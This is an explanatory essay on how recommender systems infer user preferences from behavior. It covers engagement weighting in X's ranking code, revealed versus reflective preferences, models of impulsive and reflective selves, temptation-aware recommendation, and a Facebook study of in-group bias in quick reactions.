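# Do Algorithmic Predictions of User Preferences Reveal What Users Want or Distort It?

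## How platforms infer preferences and what counts as getting them right

A recommender system is software that uses predictions about a person to choose or order the items they see. Recommender systems arrange the posts on Facebook, the videos on YouTube, the films on Netflix and the products on Amazon. They all depend on preference inference, which means using data about a person, usually a record of past behavior, to estimate what that person wants. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about how well these estimates match what people want, and about what "want" should mean when someone's clicks, survey answers and later regrets conflict.

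In the 2000s, before this kind of ranking, Facebook and Twitter users saw posts from the accounts they had subscribed to. Resharing then let posts spread beyond the original poster's followers. Since about 2016, ranking software has chosen more and more of what users see, and TikTok's main page relies on it almost entirely. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, a 2023 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, traces this history. Even just the order of posts matters a great deal, because people stop reading before the end. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds.

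### From logged behavior to a ranked feed

Platforms infer preferences in a loop. A platform logs what a person does with each item, such as liking it, replying to it or buying it, and trains a model on those logs to predict how likely the person is to take each kind of action on a new item. It multiplies the predicted probability $p_k$ of each action $k$ by a weight $w_k$, adds the products to get the item's score, $S=\sum_k w_k p_k$, and ranks the items by score. It then logs how the person responds to the items it shows and uses the new data in the next round of training.

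The weights a platform gives to likes and replies can change which post ranks first. In an invented example, a reader has a 10% chance of liking post A and a 1% chance of replying to it, and a 4% chance of doing each for post B. If a like counts 1 and a reply counts 10, post A scores 0.10 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.20 and post B scores 0.04 × 1 + 0.04 × 10 = 0.44. Post B ranks first, although the reader is two and a half times as likely to like post A. If a reply counted less than 2, post A would rank first. The predictions could be perfect in both cases, and no amount of data on likes and replies can show whether a reply should count 1 or 10.

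Li and Gao (2026), who rebuilt the ranking software of X (formerly Twitter) from its published code for *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, also treat predicting reactions as forecasting and setting the weights as a judgment by the platform. In X's 2023 weights, a reply counted 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5, so a reply outweighed a like 27 to 1. The weights X published in August 2026 cut the reply to 5. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of the new code, says a like still counts 0.5, which makes the ratio 10 to 1, as in the example. Antipov (2026) noted in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian trade-press report, that copying a link counts 40 times as much as a like.

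The weights in such ratios multiply the predicted probability of each action, not the number of likes and replies a post has already received. A rare action needs a large weight to affect the total much, so each weight is partly an adjustment for scale and partly a judgment about what matters. An outsider cannot easily separate the two, so a ratio of ten to one doesn't establish that the platform values one reply as much as ten likes.

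Companies care about revenue, about users coming back, and perhaps about users being happy. Narayanan argues that the software gets no feedback on how a single post affects those goals, but it can measure engagement (activity such as clicks, likes, replies and time spent) immediately for every post in the feed. Platforms therefore score engagement as a proxy, and they have replaced one proxy with another when the results were bad enough. Until 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how likely people were to click on them, and misleading thumbnails became widespread. It then switched to expected watch time.

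A production system includes more than the formula. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) describes four stages in the 2025 version of X's main feed, in which the software gathers some 1,700 candidate posts, ranks them, filters out posts that are too old, already seen or flagged as unsafe, and mixes the rest with advertisements. A post that never becomes a candidate cannot earn a like, so the logs don't show how users would have responded to posts the system didn't offer. Outsiders could check little of the ranking, because the 2025 release lacked the trained models and many of the values the code runs on. The 2023 release had a similar gap, and Twitter had to publish its weights separately. Narayanan explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that Twitter kept the weights in a separate file because engineers change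 them often.

### Revealed preference, and when choices mislead

The idea that behavior shows what people want predates computers. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed inferring people's preferences from their purchases, an approach economists call revealed preference. If a person buys *a* when they could have afforded *b*, the purchase reveals that they prefer *a* to *b*. As long as the person is consistent, and never picks *b* when *a* is also affordable, an economist can work out how they rank their options without asking them. The approach is attractive because people have a reason to choose carefully when they spend money, and because records of purchases are plentiful.

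A feed that ranks by predicted engagement applies Samuelson's assumption that choices reveal preferences to clicks, where it fits less well. Samuelson's shopper chooses among known options at known prices, while someone scrolling through a feed sees posts the platform has selected, one after another, and can like them for free.

Even for purchases and savings, economists accept the assumption only some of the time. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, define revealed preferences as the tastes that would make sense of a person's observed actions, and normative preferences as the person's actual interests. They name five conditions under which the two are likelier to part:

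- passive choice, where a person goes along with a default, as with a video that plays automatically
- complexity
- limited personal experience with the options
- marketing by third parties
- choices over time, where the pleasure comes now and the cost comes later

Spending an evening on a social media app can meet most of these conditions at once, while buying the same brand of milk every week meets almost none, so it's probably fine to infer a preference from the milk purchases.

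Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023), in *Human bias in algorithm design*, give an example in which the preference an algorithm infers depends on the setting of the choice. Employees save more for retirement when the deduction comes out of future raises than out of present pay. An algorithm trained on the first group would infer that people like to save, and one trained on the second would infer that they do not. Each would predict its own group well. Morewedge and colleagues also point to a distortion that involves no human error. New and unusual items generate little data, so systems tend to recommend what is already popular.

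### Yardsticks for a correct inference

Morewedge and colleagues report that Netflix users tend to fill their watch lists with highbrow films but end up streaming the lowbrow shows that the software recommends. Whether the software has predicted their preferences correctly depends on what one compares its predictions with, and researchers use at least five standards.

The software is right by the standard of momentary choice, because people watch what it offers. This standard has the most data behind it and requires no theory of what people think or feel. But it also counts every lapse as a preference. Most smokers want to quit, for example, but a system that learned only from their purchases would keep offering them cigarettes.

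The watch list is closer to a stated preference, what people say they want when asked, and the software looks worse by that standard. But stating a preference takes little effort, and a list of serious films may describe the viewer someone would like to be more than the films they would enjoy. Surveys can also mislead. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, cite research by Schuman and Ludwig in which changing the order of the questions changed how people described their own values. People often know that they like one thing better than another without knowing why, so their explanations can be guesses. For this reason Morewedge and colleagues, who criticize revealed preference, want to combine behavior with survey answers rather than replace it altogether.

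Critics of engagement ranking usually judge it against reflective preferences, meaning what people want after deliberation. Kleinberg et al. (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, adopt this standard, defining "preferences" as what people would choose if they chose more deliberately and consciously, but they concede that "we cannot ever hope to measure true preferences". Deliberation also does not always improve a choice. Kleinberg et al. acknowledge that quick automatic responses can beat careful ones in familiar situations where people have had plenty of practice. Nor does deliberation always produce a stable answer. When Slovic and Tversky (1974, discussed by Armstrong and Mindermann) asked people which choice was rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles, people disagreed, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers.

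Another measure is how people feel afterward. In one study, researchers paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The users reported higher well-being, and once they could return, they used Facebook 22% less than before, which is decent evidence that some of their earlier use was habit. But the study didn't identify which posts were the problem, and a ranking system has to evaluate each post. Later satisfaction is also less reliable if recommendations change people's tastes, because people then judge by standards the system helped to form.

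Economists often prefer to measure preferences by willingness to pay, which puts very different goods on one scale and lets them calculate consumer surplus, what a purchase is worth to the buyer minus the price. But someone with little money will offer little even for something they badly want. Willingness to pay can also be unstable. In an experiment by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, again reported by Armstrong and Mindermann, the last digits of people's social security numbers shifted what they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

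The same feed can meet one standard and fail another, so a claim that personalization makes people "better off" means little until we know which standard it is based on.

### The inversion problem

Kleinberg et al. illustrate the gap between behavior and preference with a hypothetical "smart pantry" that tracks what its owner eats and orders more of it. The manufacturer has no bad motive, since it profits only if owners like the pantry enough to buy another or recommend it. The milk never runs out, and the pantry occasionally orders a sample of something new that the owner loves. But the owner cannot resist Doritos and used to limit how many they ate by keeping only a few small bags in the house. Because the Doritos always get eaten, the pantry orders bigger bags, then more of them. The owner ends up eating far more than they want to and cannot decide whether the pantry is worth having.

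The pantry promised to learn what its owner prefers, and it learned what its owner will eat. Kleinberg et al. call the missing step an inversion problem: the goal concerns a mental state, such as a preference, and the data contain only behavior that reflects this state imperfectly. To get from one to the other, somebody has to run the process backward. (A formal model of such a divided user, one part impulsive and one part deliberate, gives the story its mathematics.)

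They compare the problem to sonar. A submarine commander who wants a picture of the surrounding sea has only a list of how long each echo took to return. Converting those times into distances requires a model of how fast sound travels in water, which depends on temperature, pressure and salinity. Without that model, collecting more echoes would not help. Behavioral data also need a model to interpret them, but this is easier to miss because a click already seems to mean something.

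For the same reason, more data alone cannot close the gap. Even if the pantry predicted every snack to the minute, its orders would be just as bad, because the mistake is treating consumption as the target. Combining several goals in one score does not help either if every goal is a kind of behavior.

Kleinberg et al. argue that psychology and the right additional data can help platforms infer what users want. Clicking is more automatic than finishing an article or writing a comment, so when these quick and slow signals differ, a designer should suspect that temptation is driving the quick ones. An audit of Facebook found more bias toward users' own groups in the ranking of posts, which learns from quick reactions, than in friend suggestions, which learn from slower choices. Small surveys can also improve predictions about people who were not surveyed. If a sample shows that 50-year-old pantry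 owners regret eating more than a handful of Doritos a week and 18-year-old athletes mostly do not, the manufacturer can apply the pattern to similar customers.

People click on the top results in a search engine partly because they are on top. Researchers measured this habit with eye-tracking and corrected for it, and rankings improved even though the researchers didn't fully understand what searchers were thinking.

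These remedies have limits, some of which Kleinberg et al. acknowledge. Less automatic signals are still biased. For example, someone may put effort into an angry reply and still wish they had never seen the post. Estimating what a person would do with full reflection means going beyond the most deliberate behavior in the data, which requires an assumption about how the pattern continues. Designers need to know the size of the effects involved, but psychology research mostly establishes their direction. The whole procedure also depends on surveys, which have the weaknesses of stated preference.

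### Goals and errors that look the same

A theorem by Armstrong and Mindermann limits what even a very capable system can infer about a person's wants from behavior alone. They write behavior as $\pi = p(R)$, where $R$ is what the person wants and $p$, the "planner", is everything that turns wants into actions, including biases and mistakes. An observer sees only $\pi$ and has to recover both $p$ and $R$. They prove that for any behavior and any goals, some planner would turn those goals into that behavior, because a planner can be defined to produce the observed behavior no matter what the person wants.

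A person offered an apple or a bag of crisps might always take the crisps. They may want the crisps and choose well, want the apple but always choose the option they like less, or have no preference and reach for the crisps by reflex. All three explanations lead to the same prediction, that the person will keep taking crisps, but they have different implications for what to stock. Watching for longer does not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

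Armstrong and Mindermann's more surprising result is that choosing the simplest theory that fits the data, as scientists usually do, fails here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a theory. The three readings above are all very short, since each consists of the behavior plus a trivial rule. A believable account, in which the person enjoys crisps, means to eat fewer and gives in when tired, has to specify how often they give in and by how much, so it should take a longer program, though this step is argued and conjectured, not proved. Every believable account also has a mirror image of about the same length. If a reversed planner is defined by $-p(R) = p(-R)$, then with the reversed goals $-R$ it returns $p(R)$, the same behavior as before, but from a person who wants the opposite of everything.

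Nobody believes in the mirror-image person. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people rule out such readings using shared assumptions about what humans are like, which do not come from the behavior under study. A mild assumption, such as that people mostly get what they want in simple and familiar choices, rules out the absurd cases. It does not settle the practical dispute, because "likes crisps" and "has trouble resisting crisps" are both plausible descriptions of someone. Asking the person is a good idea, but their answer is also behavior, and treating it as sincere and well informed requires another assumption. The theorem does not make preference inference hopeless, but it does mean that every system that infers preferences depends on an assumption about human error, even a system that counts every click as a want.

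### Three kinds of cost

An inference about a person's preferences can make that person worse off whether it is right or wrong. Suppose a shopper would pay up to $50 for lamp A and up to $30 for lamp B. Each lamp costs the shop $10 to supply and sells for $20. If the shopper buys lamp A, the sale creates $40 of value above cost, of which the shopper keeps $30 and the shop $10.

If the shop's software misjudges the shopper's taste and shows only lamp B, the sale creates $20 instead of $40. Nobody gets the other $20, which is the loss from a worse match between people and items.

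Suppose instead that the software estimates the shopper's taste exactly and the shop uses that estimate to charge $45 for lamp A. The shopper's surplus falls from $30 to $5, and the shop's rises from $10 to $35. The total is still $40, but the accurate estimate has allowed the shop to capture $25 that would have gone to the shopper.

Shoppers who suspect that their browsing affects the price may also waste effort disguising their preferences, for example by clicking on lamps they dislike. This is strategic behavior, which means acting differently toward items to influence what the algorithm shows later. If the disguise takes $5 worth of the shopper's time and the shop spends $3 on software to detect it, the total drops from $40 to $32, whether or not the software works.

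Economists call the poor match and the wasted effort efficiency losses because they reduce the total value that everyone gains. They don't call the transfer an efficiency loss because it changes only who gets that value, though it can still harm the shopper. A transfer can become an efficiency loss if the shop asks too much. If it asks $55, the shopper walks away and the whole $40 is lost.

Users of free services mostly give attention instead of money. Another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute explains that companies tune their feeds for longer sessions and more frequent visits because they sell that attention to advertisers. If a user spends ten extra minutes on a feed but would rather have slept, those minutes are partly a transfer to the platform, to the extent that it earns money from them. They are also partly a loss if the sleep was worth more to the user than the minutes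 were to the platform and its advertisers. Valuing the sleep again requires choosing a yardstick. The lamp calculation took the shopper's $50 at face value, but if the shopper would not want a lamp on reflection, the sale that looked best was a mistake.

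## A model of a well-meaning platform that misreads its users

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives a mathematical model of the smart pantry's problem. The platform in the model cares only about making its users happy but can observe only how long they stay. If it assumes that a long session is a good one, users still end up with a feed they regret using, even though the model leaves out advertising revenue, an obvious explanation for such regret. A volunteer who wrote a browser plug-in to re-rank the feed on users' behalf would make the same mistake, because the plug-in could learn only from their behavior.

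### Two selves and two phases

The model splits the user in two. An impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen. A reflective self thinks ahead, decides whether to open the app, and decides when to close it if the impulsive self allows. Four numbers describe what happens:

- $p$ is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self. When it does, the user goes straight on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness", the quality that makes people want one more potato chip.
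- $q$ is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self is still interested.
- $v$ is the average value of an item to the reflective self while that interest lasts.
- $W$ is what the user could have gained elsewhere in the time one item takes.

In the first phase of a session, the reflective self still benefits from the items and would continue anyway, so impulse makes no difference. The user sees one item, and then the phase starts over with probability $q$, so the expected number of items in the phase, $L$, satisfies $L = 1 + qL$, which gives $L = 1/(1-q)$. Each item is worth $v$ and takes time worth $W$, so the phase adds $(v-W)/(1-q)$ to the user's utility.

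The second phase begins when the reflective self has had enough. It would now like to leave, but it gets to decide only when an item fails to hook the impulsive self. With probability $p$ the user sees another item and is then in the same position, so the expected number of extra items is $M = p(1+M)$, or $p/(1-p)$. The reflective self gets nothing from these items and still loses $W$ on each, so the phase subtracts $pW/(1-p)$. Adding the phases together gives

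$$\text{expected utility} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad \text{expected length} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Utility here means what the reflective self gains from using the app rather than spending the same time elsewhere. It doesn't include the impulsive self's pleasure. If expected utility is below zero, the reflective self anticipates this and never opens the app, so both quantities fall to zero.

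### Ten items, worth ten or nothing

Take $v = 2$ and $W = 1$, so that each item is worth twice the time it takes.

| Feed | $p$ | $q$ | Expected length | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pull on impulse | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| Moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| As moreish as the user will accept | 5/6 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |
| Longer-lasting interest | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |

Suppose the platform starts with a feed that has no pull on impulse, then tests changes that make it more moreish. At $p = 0.8$ the user sees four items they didn't want, so the session grows from 5 items to 9 while utility drops from 5 to 1. At $p = 5/6$ the session reaches 10 items and utility falls to zero, and just beyond that point the user quits.

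If the platform instead finds material that holds the reflective self's interest for longer, raising $q$ to 0.9 with $p$ still at zero, the average session is also 10 items but the user gains 10. The platform can't tell from session length that this user benefited while the other would have been just as well off staying away.

A company that raised $p$ while tracking session length would see sessions get steadily longer and then suddenly collapse. Kleinberg and colleagues connect this with heavy users who announce that they are deleting their accounts. The collapse is abrupt partly because the basic model assumes that interest switches off all at once. Kleinberg and colleagues also analyze a version in which each item is worth a little less than the one before. In that version, the reflective self responds to a more moreish feed by planning to leave earlier, so session length rises, drops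 a bit and rises again, while utility changes without jumps. A platform might then get some warning before the user left for good.

### The content manifold

A platform picks videos by topic, length or format and cannot set $p$ directly. Each choice brings some combination of $p$, $q$ and $v$ that the platform cannot see. Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of available combinations the content manifold. They compare some manifolds to salad, where whatever keeps people eating is also good for them, and others to junk food.

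Temptation and value often rise together, since a funny video may be both harder to stop watching and more enjoyable. Let $v$ rise with $p$, from 2 when $p$ is zero toward 3 as $p$ approaches 1, and keep $q = 0.8$ and $W = 1$. The user is then best off at a $p$ of about 0.55, with sessions of 6.2 items and a utility of 6.5, compared with 5 from a feed with no moreishness. Beyond that point, raising $p$ makes sessions longer but leaves the user worse off. A platform that maximized session length would raise $p$ to about 0.905, where sessions last 14.5 items and utility is zero.

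The harm also speeds up as a feed includes more moreish content. Mixing sources of content averages their parameters, so a feed that takes half its items from a source with $p = 0$ and half from one with $p = 0.8$, with $v$ and $q$ the same in both, has $p = 0.4$. With the original numbers, the user's utility falls from 5 to 4.3 as $p$ rises from 0 to 0.4, and then from 4.3 to 1 as $p$ rises to 0.8.

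Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging content on a manifold is worse for the user than the best available, it must either be more moreish or hold interest longer while offering less value per item. The second can happen without any weakness of will. Suppose someone who wants to fix a leaking tap could watch either two good videos worth 3 each or ten rambling ones worth 1.3 each. After subtracting $W = 1$ for each video, the good ones leave them 4 better off and the rambling ones only 3, but the rambling session lasts ten videos instead of two.

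Engagement is a good proxy when no available content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value per item. More precisely, if $p$ never exceeds $\alpha$ and $v$ always lies within $\beta$ of some value $v_0$, a platform that maximizes engagement costs the user at most

$$2\beta T + \frac{\alpha(v_0+\beta)}{1-\alpha},$$

where $T$ is the session length at the point that is best for the user. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.05, $v_0$ is 2 and $T$ is 5, the loss is at most about 0.6 out of a utility of about 5. If $p$ can go as high as 0.8, the limit on the loss rises to 8.7 and guarantees nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues do not estimate these numbers for any real platform, so the theorem leaves open which feeds are salad.

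### What else a platform could look at

A platform that sees only session length can confuse good sessions with bad ones. Companies also know how many people open the app, which helps a lot in telling the two apart. People differ in $W$ because some have better things to do. With $p = 0$, the feed in the example attracts anyone whose $W$ is below 2. With $p = 0.8$, it attracts only those whose $W$ is below about 1.1. So making the feed more moreish lengthens sessions among the people who remain but drives others away, while raising $q$ lengthens sessions without driving anyone away. A company could misread its users over a long period only if it discounted its own user counts, or if people kept coming for reasons outside the model, such as having all their friends there.

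Surveys are another check. Companies have far fewer survey answers than clicks, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using the answers to identify the type of manifold the platform is on, and then deciding how far to trust engagement. If users' happiness rises with session length up to a point and then falls, the content probably has high value and high moreishness. A company can also ask how long people meant to stay. In the example with $p = 0.8$, users want 5 items and see 9, and the company can infer $p$ from the 4 unwanted items. Eliminating unwanted use would be a poor goal, because a platform could meet it by having no users. In the example where value rises with moreishness, even the user's best feed includes about 1.2 unwanted items per session.

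A platform can use design changes as experiments to learn which content is moreish. Autoplay raises $p$ because it removes a moment at which the reflective self could step in. If it lengthens viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. A suggested break adds such a moment. We can model a break as an item with no value and no pull that leaves interest untouched ($p = 0$, $v = 0$, $q = 1$). If breaks replace one item in ten, utility rises from 1 to about 1.9 in the feed with $p = 0.8$. In the feed with no moreishness, utility falls from 5 to about 4.4, because the breaks only interrupt someone who was happy to continue. The right number of breaks therefore depends on the content around them.

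A small experiment on Netflix fits the prediction about autoplay. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) followed 76 American users and found that disabling the feature significantly reduced key measures of viewing. UChicago News, in *UChicago scientists study the hidden cost of Netflix's autoplay*, quotes the lead author, Brennan Schaffner, arguing that a five-second countdown hardly gives viewers time to recall why they opened the app. The drop alone doesn't prove that the lost viewing was unwanted, because having to press a button can also put off someone who would have enjoyed the next episode. The experiment shows that $p$, or something like it, responds to design, but a survey would be needed to establish regret.

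Showing more options makes it more likely that one will tempt the impulsive self, a risk that ordinary models of choice leave out. If each thumbnail has a 10% chance of tempting it, two thumbnails have a 19% chance and ten have a 65% chance. A platform that tests different numbers of thumbnails and keeps whichever yields the longest sessions will usually show more than is good for the user. But a reflective self that worries about staying too long can become pickier when it has more options, and Kleinberg and colleagues construct a case in which extra options raise utility and shorten the session.

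### How well the assumptions hold

The model stipulates that the reflective self is the real one, and its conclusions depend heavily on this assumption. Items a user watches after losing interest may still give the impulsive self some pleasure. If that pleasure counts as worth 0.5 per item, the feed with $p = 0.8$ is worth 3, not 1. If it counts as worth 1 per item, the four extra items do no harm.

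*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) provides evidence that people side with their reflective selves. The researchers had about 2,000 American adults install an app that recorded their screen time. A randomly chosen group could also use the app to set daily limits, which they usually could not override on the spot. In that group, 78% chose to set limits that constrained them and kept using them through the final weeks. The group's use of social media, browsers and YouTube fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, and participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to have the feature for three weeks. People who give up money to restrict themselves act as if part of them disagrees with how they spend their time. However, the surveys had walked participants through setting limits that matched their stated ideal, and the researchers expect that the feature alone would have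 had a smaller effect.

In a brief for the Brookings Institution, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) return to the experiment in *Digital addiction* and stress how much people differ. They attribute an average of 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use, to self-control problems, but the figure was under 10 minutes for 22% of participants and over 100 for 13%. Time spent is a tolerable guide to what the first group wants but a bad one for the second, so a platform that uses one formula for everybody will badly misread some users. Overuse costs Americans about $20 billion a year in consumer surplus, while estimates of what individual platforms are worth to them run from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year. This looks like the middle of the model's range, where the feed wastes people's time but is still worth opening.

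The model also assumes that the reflective self correctly forecasts what a visit will be like. If a user expects $p$ to be 0.8 when it is really 0.9, they expect to gain 1 from each visit but lose 4, and the quitting point no longer protects them. The measured errors are much smaller. Allcott and colleagues found that people without limits or payments underestimated their use over the next three weeks by 6.1 minutes a day, about 4%, even after a reminder of their recent use. In the worked example, a user who expects 10 items and gets 10.4 loses only 0.4. But predicting minutes is easier than predicting how worthwhile they will be, and good predictions did not always lead to forward-looking behavior.

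The evidence for that gap comes from a second treatment, in which the researchers paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. It was still down 19 minutes a day in the three weeks after the payments ended and 12 minutes in the three weeks after that, which indicates a habit. Participants predicted these lasting effects quite accurately. Yet in the weeks between learning of the payments and receiving them, when cutting back would have made the later reduction easier, they cut back only 12% as much as a fully forward-looking person would have. The habit also conflicts with the model's fixed $p$, since a feed's pull depends partly on how much someone used it last month.

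Finally, the model treats items as independent draws, so only their mix matters, not their order. Experiments by Kaitlin Woolley and Marissa Sharif suggest that order matters too. Viewing similar items in a row makes people want more of the same kind, because the category comes to mind more easily and people then believe it to be more enjoyable (American Marketing Association, 2023). Woolley told Fleischman (2021) that "people wanted to keep watching more and more". In a small user study with 1,000 short videos, *WatchLens* (2026) changed only the rule for picking what to recommend beside the current video, and found that recommending similar videos increased session length and total watch time. A platform can thus lengthen sessions by rearranging the items it already has. It is again unclear whether doing so raises $p$ or $q$, since Woolley and Sharif's subjects apparently thought they were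 enjoying themselves.

### Temptation in choosing what to watch

In the model so far, temptation affects how long people stay. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, ask how it affects which item they pick, and go on to design a recommender system that allows for it. They give each item an enrichment $e$, its inherent value to this particular user, and a temptation $t$, its pull at the moment of choice. The user picks the option with the highest score,

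$$\lambda e + (1-\lambda)t,$$

from the recommended items and one outside option, which is whatever else they could be doing. When users rate an item afterward, the same formula applies with a larger $\lambda$, since people reflect more when they rate than when they choose.

A platform can recover $e$ and $t$ because choices and ratings weight them differently. If $\lambda$ is 0.25 for choices and 0.75 for ratings, a cat video that scores 8 in choices and 4 in ratings must have $e = 2$ and $t = 10$. The platform also has to estimate the weights and how attractive and how enriching people's outside options are. Anwar and colleagues propose short surveys to estimate how enriching those options are.

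They illustrate their rule with a person who might otherwise gamble online and a student who should be studying for an exam. The numbers here are invented, with $\lambda = 0.25$.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informational video on language models | 9 | 0 | 2.25 |
| *MythBusters* | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Cat video | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| Gambling (outside option) | 0 | 7 | 5.25 |
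| Studying (outside option) | 10 | 2 | 4 |

If the platform offers the gambler the most enriching video, they ignore it and gamble, for an enrichment of 0. The cat video keeps them from gambling but gives them only 2. *MythBusters* is just tempting enough to keep them from gambling, and it gives them 6. Offering *MythBusters* to the student would be a mistake, because it would replace studying, which gives them 10. The platform does best by offering the student the informational video, which they will ignore and go back to studying.

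The general rule is to recommend the item with the highest expected enrichment, counting what the user gains from the outside option if they turn the item down. Anwar and colleagues prove that applying this rule separately in each round is optimal when the platform knows everything except which outside option is available in that round. Adding recommendations can do serious harm in this model, whereas in a standard model an unwanted suggestion wastes at most the time it takes to ignore it.

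They tested the rule in a simulation with 1,000 users, 250 items and 100 outside options, comparing it with recommendations based on enrichment, temptation, ratings or clicks alone. The rule performed best in every scenario they report, even when the system estimated users' tastes from past choices and ratings. When the platform's items were more enriching than the alternatives, recommending by clicks did better than recommending by ratings or enrichment alone, because it kept people away from worse pastimes. An engagement-based system can therefore serve people's reflective preferences better than one that recommends only what is good for them.

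The test on real data provides limited evidence that the method works. MovieLens, a film-rating site, supplied 32 million ratings from about 201,000 users, but its data do not record which films people saw recommended or what they chose. Anwar and colleagues reconstructed the choices from the timestamps of ratings, treated films outside their sample as outside options, and assumed that ratings reflect enrichment only. They fitted their model to the result to infer temptation, then used the fitted model to simulate 50 rounds of viewing. Their rule beat recommendations based on ratings or clicks, but the simulated users follow the model that the rule was built for, so its success mainly confirms that the method is internally consistent.

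Anwar and colleagues deny that their system is paternalistic. They argue that any recommender has to serve one of a user's two selves, and that users could choose at the outset between their system and one that maximizes engagement. They expect users always to pick theirs, because the self that chooses in advance is the reflective one. That may well be true of a choice made once, in a calm moment. But asking in advance favors the reflective self, and it would be harder to tell what someone wanted if they switched back to the other feed every evening. The design is better suited to services such as Netflix and YouTube, where people select what to watch, than to social feeds, where seeing an item is nearly the same as consuming it.

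### What it takes to steer the algorithm

Both models so far make the platform responsible for giving users what they want. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) assumes a platform that maximizes engagement and asks what its users would have to do to get what they want. A user's reflective self decides whether to engage with a recommendation, and the impulsive self decides for how long. In one example, someone at work wants calm music but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting and hard to turn off. Suppose the person listens to 10 songs when the platform plays the singer and 4 when it plays calm music. If the listener always accepts both, the platform gets more engagement by playing the singer. For calm music to produce more engagement, the listener has to accept the singer less than 40% of the time.

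Refusing has a price, because the listener does like the singer. Let an accepted recommendation of the singer be worth $r_a$ to them and one of calm music $r_b$, with $r_b$ larger. Suppose also that most other users want the singer, so the algorithm plays the singer by default, and that one refusal is enough to show it what this listener wants. The listener can accept the singer every time, or refuse once, get nothing in that round, and have calm music from then on. If they value each round at a fraction $\gamma$ of the one before, refusing pays when $\gamma r_b > r_a$. Shirali expresses this as a planning horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, which must exceed

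$$\frac{r_b}{r_b - r_a}.$$

With $r_b = 10$ and $r_a = 8$, the listener has to plan more than 5 rounds ahead, and with $r_a = 9$, more than 10. Listeners who plan less far ahead accept the singer every time, so the algorithm keeps playing the singer. The listener has to plan furthest ahead when the two options are almost equally good, but each wrong recommendation then does little harm.

The result is purely theoretical and relies on two strong assumptions, that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm has an accurate model of how every kind of user behaves. Experiments that Shirali cites suggest that people act strategically toward recommendations, but the paper does not measure how far ahead they plan.

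A button for showing disinterest can make this easier if it takes little effort to press. It lets the listener tell the algorithm what they want without giving up the singer's songs entirely. If pressing it lowers the listener's payoff by 0.5 and the other numbers stay the same, with $r_a = 8$, the required horizon falls from 5 rounds to 3.65. But the button helps less as the tempting item becomes more gripping. If the singer held the listener for 100 songs instead of 10, the algorithm would switch to calm music only if the listener accepted the singer less than 4% of the time. The listener would then have to refuse the singer almost as often with the button as without it, and pressing it would no longer be worth the 0.5.

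## Facebook: reacting to posts and choosing friends

A platform usually can't tell whether a click was an impulse or a decision, but some parts of a platform collect more impulsive behavior than others. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, used this difference to test whether algorithms infer preferences less accurately from hasty behavior. They compared two Facebook algorithms. News Feed ranked posts from people's friends, groups and pages, and learned largely from quick reactions to posts. People You May Know suggested new friends, and learned from people's choices of whom to befriend, which they make less often and more carefully. If hasty behavior does lead to worse inferences, News Feed's rankings should match users' preferences less closely than People You May Know's suggestions do.

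The researchers looked for misreadings caused by users' favoritism toward their own group. Psychologists have found that people show more prejudice in snap decisions than in slow ones. Someone who is equally glad to hear from friends of any race may still spend longer on posts by friends of their own race without noticing. An algorithm that treats that extra time as a sign of interest would infer a preference the person doesn't hold on reflection.

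### How haste could bias a ranking

In the study's model, a post has a value $u$ to the user, meaning what they would want after deliberation. The chance that the user engages with it is

$$\frac{e^{u(1-bg)}}{1+e^{u(1-bg)}},$$

where $g$ is 1 if the post comes from someone outside the user's group (the "out-group") and 0 if it comes from someone inside it. The bias $b$ is larger when people act automatically. Take posts with $u = 1$. The user engages with 73% of those from their own group. If $b$ is 0.1 in slow decisions and 0.3 in quick ones, they engage with 71% of equally valuable out-group posts when deciding slowly and 67% when deciding quickly. An algorithm trained on the quick decisions therefore sees a gap of about 6 points instead of 2.

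In this model, any prejudice that survives deliberation counts as a preference. Agan and colleagues describe quick and slow thinking as two systems, a description that psychologists dispute. Melnikoff (2025) reports that automatic evaluations are also shaped by the more sophisticated kind of computation usually credited to deliberation. The hypothesis can still hold, because it requires only that quick choices be more biased than slow ones, whatever produces them.

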